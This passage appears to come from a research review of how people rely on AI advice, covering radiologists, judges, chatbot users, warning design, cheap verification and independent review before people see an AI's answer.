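Freel and colleagues conclude that people were less forgiving in the military setting than in the social media setting, although overall trust did not differ significantly between the two. In the military setting, trust was 0.85 points lower among people who saw a severe error at the end than among those who saw no error, a significant difference. The same comparison in the social media setting showed a difference of 0.55 points, which was not significant.

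The reported p-values test each drop separately, not whether the two drops differ. The researchers also corrected them strictly for multiple comparisons. If the correction covered all 120 pairs among the 16 groups, the uncorrected p-value for the social media drop would be about .003. The two drops differ by 0.30 points, with a standard error of about 0.26 implied by the reported p-values, so the data are compatible with equal drops in both settings.

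### Doctors and judges

Professionals can also follow wrong advice in fields where errors do great harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

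| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns reflects both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without them.

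*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a similar pattern among 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnosis. Correct AI support made them more accurate, but incorrect support made them less accurate than they were with no AI support. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians also tended to accept a language model's suggestions, even when the suggestions were wrong.

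These experiments show that expertise does not prevent people from following bad advice, but they don't show how higher stakes affect reliance. A radiologist in an experiment knows that no patient will go untreated because of a wrong rating. To measure the effect of stakes, an experimenter would have to vary the consequences of an error while keeping the images equally difficult.

Judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial have real consequences. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but several other studies found that judges often overrode such recommendations. The judges in the trial would have reached many of the same decisions without the tool, so 70% agreement does not show that they relied on it in 70% of cases.

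Overriding the tool was sometimes the better choice. In one study of 62 judges that the review describes, some outperformed the algorithm, and those judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges with aggravating circumstances. They may have been more cautious where a mistake could lead to someone being injured, or they may have used information that the algorithm lacked.

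### Questions in real conversations

Records of ordinary chatbot use avoid the artificial stakes of a laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's answer. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those cases.

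Biswas and Lin compared topics but not stakes. Among conversations with at least five such replies, they identified the 10% with the most questioning. This group included 14.0% of the technical help conversations, 12.4% of the information-seeking ones and 5.2% of the writing ones. Topic is a poor measure of stakes, since someone seeking information might want a film's release date or a drug's side effects. People may question technical advice more because faulty code visibly fails.

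Another team could sort the same conversations by how much harm a wrong answer might do, but it would still miss any checking outside the chat, because the records do not show searches or clicks on links. Biswas and Lin also had to leave out answers that the user never replied to. This would exclude someone who reads worrying medical advice and phones a doctor instead of replying, so a comparison of high- and low-stakes conversations could miss the most careful users.

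### Telling people what an error would cost

People cannot match their checking to the stakes if they don't know the stakes. A tax program could tell its users which wrong answers might bring a large penalty and which would change nothing. The maze and film-quiz experiments suggest that people become more careful when an error costs them money. In *When Should I Trust This?*, many people said they checked answers on high-stakes subjects, but as a group they did not check consistently.

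Knowing how serious an error would be does not help people tell which answers are wrong. Johnson's participants had good reason to be careful and spent more time on their decisions, but they followed wrong advice more often.

A warning that only raises alarm can also make people reject the aid when they should check it. It makes acting on the answer seem dangerous without explaining how to use the answer safely. If checking is slow or people don't know how, refusing the advice is the easiest way to feel safe, and it may also protect them from blame for following a machine. But refusing discards the aid's correct answers along with its mistakes, so it helps only if the alternative is better than the aid.

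Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI system for the dose of a medicine. The system gets 2% of doses wrong, people working from memory get 10% wrong, and people who read the leaflet get none wrong. A warning about overdoses makes 400 of them unwilling to accept the system's answer as it stands.

| | Accept the answer | Use memory | Read the leaflet | Wrong doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
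| Warning alone | 600 | 400 | 0 | 52 |
| Warning with the leaflet's dosage line beside it | 600 | 0 | 400 | 12 |

The warning alarms the same 400 people with or without the leaflet. It more than doubles the original 20 wrong doses when given alone, but prevents 8 of them when given with the leaflet. These numbers are invented, but people do sometimes turn to a worse alternative, as the students did when they chose a less accurate human expert for serious tasks.

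Many of Freel and colleagues' participants said they would want a person to review the AI's classifications before they trusted it. A useful warning would therefore tell people what to check and how. It should also appear only when an error would matter, because people may get used to a warning that comes with every answer, much as participants on the virtual ramp came to feel less at risk.

### Making checks cheap

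Chatbot users often have little to check an answer with. In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals made mistakes, but after allowing for them, Biswas and Lin still estimate at least ten appeals to authority for every web address.

Difficulty also matters in medicine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its answers become harder to confirm. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) found that people who used only a chatbot did almost no checking, while those who also used a search engine checked in more of their tasks. However, people tended to use both for harder tasks, so convenience may not explain the whole difference.

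Providing links does not ensure that people check them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people rarely used the references in chatbots' answers. ChatGPT's users were the most active, but they pointed at only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Most people were still satisfied with the answers.

A designer could instead put the evidence where people will see it without clicking, like the coloured route in the maze experiment. A financial chatbot could show the relevant sentence from a fund's fee schedule next to its claim about fees. This works only if the sentence supports the claim, and many judgements, such as whether to go to graduate school, can't be settled by a single sentence.

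A more detailed display of uncertainty can discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people who saw uncertainty for the whole answer reported using links more than people who saw a finer-grained display. One person with the finer-grained display did not check because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

How much these checks improve decisions is also uncertain. *Blending Queries and Conversations* found no significant correlation between checking and answering correctly. People may have checked mostly when a question was hard, which would hide some of the benefit. People who trust a chatbot also check it less, so those who trust it too much are the least likely to use an optional check.

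### Independent checks where an error would be catastrophic

If one unchecked mistake could kill someone, a designer should not let the check depend on how the user feels. The system can require a second person's judgement before anyone acts, and that person should give it before seeing the AI's answer.

Suppose an AI misses one dangerous drug combination in 100 and a pharmacist working alone misses one in 10. If their misses are independent, both will miss one combination in 1,000. But if the pharmacist first sees the AI's verdict that the drugs are safe, and so overlooks half the combinations the AI missed, both will miss one in 200, five times as many.

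*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who judged a classroom scenario before seeing an AI's recommendation were less likely to follow misleading advice. The experiment tested this procedure directly, although classroom scenarios are very different from drug safety decisions.

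Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest another reason to ask for a person's judgement before showing them the AI's answer. In one of their experiments, people with money at stake declined to answer 41% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 8% when they could ask one. A reviewer who is asked first can record "I don't know", a warning that an AI's confident answer might otherwise prevent.

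Independent checks take extra time, which can do harm in an emergency, and someone has to decide what happens when the AI and the reviewer disagree. They also help less when the same cases are hard for both the AI and the reviewer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that measures that make people deliberate can reduce overreliance even though users rate them less favourably, so a company that judges its product by user satisfaction may remove a check that works.

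### Testing aids under realistic stakes

Fike and colleagues reviewed experiments, most of which described a risk to participants instead of exposing them to one. They recommend comparing designs by what people do under realistic pressure, over repeated use and after the AI has made errors. High trust ratings from people with nothing to lose might not predict how people would use a chatbot in a hospital or a bank.

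To test whether the findings hold for high-stakes decisions without endangering patients, researchers can study decisions that people already have to make. A hospital could randomly assign pharmacists to different versions of a warning while keeping its usual safety procedures. It could record separately whether they accepted, checked or rejected each recommendation. If the pharmacists had rated their trust in the AI beforehand, researchers could test whether trust predicted those actions more strongly for dangerous drugs than for mild ones.

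In such a test, a difference between drugs would not necessarily come from the stakes, because dangerous drugs may also be less familiar or harder to dose. A good system also makes few errors. If the AI were wrong once in 200 recommendations, 10,000 decisions would include only about 50 chances to see whether anyone caught a mistake. Researchers could add known errors in training exercises, but the pharmacists would then know that no patient could be hurt.
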